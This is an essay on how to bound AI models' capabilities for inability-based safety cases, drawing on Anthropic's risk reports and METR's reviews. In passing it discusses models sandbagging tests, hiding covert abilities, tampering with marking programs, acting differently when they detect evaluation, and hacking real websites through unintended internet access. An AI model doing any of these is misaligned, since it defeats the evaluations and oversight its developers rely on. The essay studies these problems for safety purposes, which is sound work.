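Anthropic has a model that it calls Model 2 and uses only inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, it leads Mythos 5 by just 1.5 points, or about a month of normal progress, on the AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses. But on a measure of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Someone who knew only the index would have expected a much smaller gap.

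The older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8% on the research measure, yet Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of it in METR's software tasks. A tester might therefore suspect that Mythos 5 was holding back on the research measure, but nothing else suggests that it was hiding anything. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for internal work and given it little general training, which would explain both figures. Capability indices are averages, so one ability can improve a lot while the index barely changes.

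Comparing sibling models can also miss a hidden ability, because the same training may have led both to hide it. An older model is a better comparison in this respect because it is less likely to have been able to hide anything, but it is weaker evidence of what the new model can do.

### Results that earn a reward

A system trained to win will usually show more of its ability than one that gains nothing by winning. A chess program that has played millions of games against itself, in training that reinforced whatever led to wins, is probably playing about as well as it can. If so, its rating is close to an upper bound for that version on that hardware. Similarly, a language model's scores on programming problems during training are better evidence of its limits than its answers to a tester's questions about weapons.

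Commercial use applies the same pressure less directly. A company makes more money from a model that does difficult work well, so it keeps changing the training and the instructions until the model does. If the company has tried hard for months to get a model to run a research project and the model still chooses bad experiments, the model probably can't do much better without further training.

The bound applies only to abilities that somebody rewards a model for showing. Nobody rewards a model for escaping from its developer's computers, so a model could be good at that without ever having shown it.

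A reward can also make a system look more capable than it is. When METR tested GPT-5, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A model that gets full marks by tampering with the marking program hasn't shown that it can solve the problems, although it has shown some other ability. Testers therefore have to check for cheating before treating a rewarded score as even a lower bound on ability.

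### What would we have noticed?

If a widely used model had an extraordinary ability, someone would probably have noticed its effects by now. METR (2026) used this reasoning in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work. Its confidence came partly from weeks of public use in which no major incidents or dramatic new abilities had appeared. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It agreed with the conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate, and it pointed to the lack of public reports that anyone had automated research with the model.

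If no one has seen a model display an ability, we can still estimate an upper limit on how often it does so. If the model displays the ability on a share *p* of occasions, the chance that it never does so on *n* independent occasions is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after a million uses without a display, we can be fairly sure that the model displays the ability less than three times in a million. If people notice only one display in a hundred, the limit rises to three in ten thousand.

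If people watch a model for a long time without seeing an ability, that limits how often the model could be showing it. A model that never uses the ability would pass however long they watched. This evidence is most convincing for abilities that many users want and would recognise. If a popular chatbot could reliably predict share prices, some of its users would have become rich and others would have heard about it. The evidence is much weaker for an ability such as deceiving a company's security team, because ordinary users never ask for it.

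People may also fail to notice what a system does. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet on 141,006 occasions, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Companies may also have good reasons to keep quiet. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A lack of public reports about automated research is therefore weak evidence that nobody has automated it. A model that only employees use, like Model 2, has no public record.

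### Safe because it can't

Companies and testers use evidence of this kind in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument may be that safeguards would stop the system from doing harm, that the system wouldn't try, or that it couldn't do the harm even if it tried and nobody stopped it. The last of these is called an inability argument. It is a very good argument for a weak system, such as a spelling checker, because it doesn't depend on the system's motives.

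An argument that a system can't do something always needs an upper bound on its ability. Suppose a woman wants to keep her dog in a garden with a one-metre fence. She needs to know that the dog can't jump a metre. Seeing it jump 60 centimetres gives her only a lower bound, and watching it sleep for a week doesn't give her an upper bound either. She might reasonably rely on its breed, its age and how high its siblings can jump, which is roughly how testers use trends and sibling models.

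Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this kind about the ability to hide. Its first claim about misalignment, or unintended aims, is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A covert capability is an ability to undermine the checks the company uses to assess and control its models. If models can't do this, the company's failure to observe serious misbehaviour is good evidence that there was none.

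Much of the evidence for this claim comes from tests. In Mowshowitz's summary, the models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving only on selected occasions. But a model that was very good at these things could fail the tests on purpose. The evidence is strong only if we already have some reason to think the models aren't good at hiding, such as earlier models having been clumsy at it.

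Anthropic accepts that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. It says that if it is wrong about covert capabilities, many of its other claims fail too.

### METR's review of October 2026

On 20 October METR published an outside opinion on this part of Anthropic's argument, which covered the company's models as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and its training to give the models good aims.

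The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

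An example with invented numbers shows how much this conclusion depends on an upper bound on the model's ability. For a model to cause a catastrophe, it must be able to, it must try, and the safeguards must fail. Suppose a reviewer estimates a 50% chance that an able model would try and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. With those two estimates fixed, the risk is 0.25% if there is a 1% chance that the model is able, and 10% if there is a 40% chance.

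METR had relied on the models' limited ability before, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The argument has now lasted through several generations of models, partly because each generation still had obvious weaknesses, but the next one may not.

### Will the bounds last?

There is a reasonable case that the bounds are good enough for present models. A model hiding a dangerous ability would have had to keep it out of its training scores, benchmark results and everyday work, and still score near the trend. No single piece of evidence rules this out, but the pieces are partly independent, and all of them would have to be misleading in the same direction. Mowshowitz criticises much of Anthropic's report, but thinks its claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now and expects it to become less true over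 time.

METR, which by then had seen far more of Anthropic's private data, reached a similar conclusion about the risk that AI will automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, published the same day, METR adds that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are also very uncertain about it.

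The usual tests also no longer set an upper limit on a system's ability. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, and that the company is less sure than before that the risk is low.

Models are also better at noticing tests, which makes their failures harder to interpret. Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during automated audits and counted the transcripts in which a model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how this changed the models' behaviour. A model may behave better, worse or no differently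 when it suspects a test. Without knowing which, a tester can't say how far an audit result applies outside the audit.

In 2025, METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, partly because it could review the model's reasoning. It warned that this approach would need considerable work as models improved. Newer models' reasoning is harder to monitor, so this evidence is getting weaker even though testers need it more.

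The margin is also shrinking because agents are becoming more capable. In its June progress report, METR (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Current agents can complete some of these tasks that would take a person weeks. In the same month, METR judged Mythos 5 unable to reliably automate research projects that take several weeks. The two findings are compatible because an agent can check its copy against the original program but has no such reference for choosing the next experiment. Still, the longest MirrorCode tasks that agents can complete are now about as long, in weeks, as the research projects that they mustn't be able to automate.

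The dog's owner can rely on a rough estimate as long as the highest jump she has seen is 60 centimetres. After a jump of 95, she would need either a much more accurate estimate or a higher fence. For AI systems, the higher fence would be better safeguards and better evidence about what the systems are trying to do. METR trusted these parts of Anthropic's case least.
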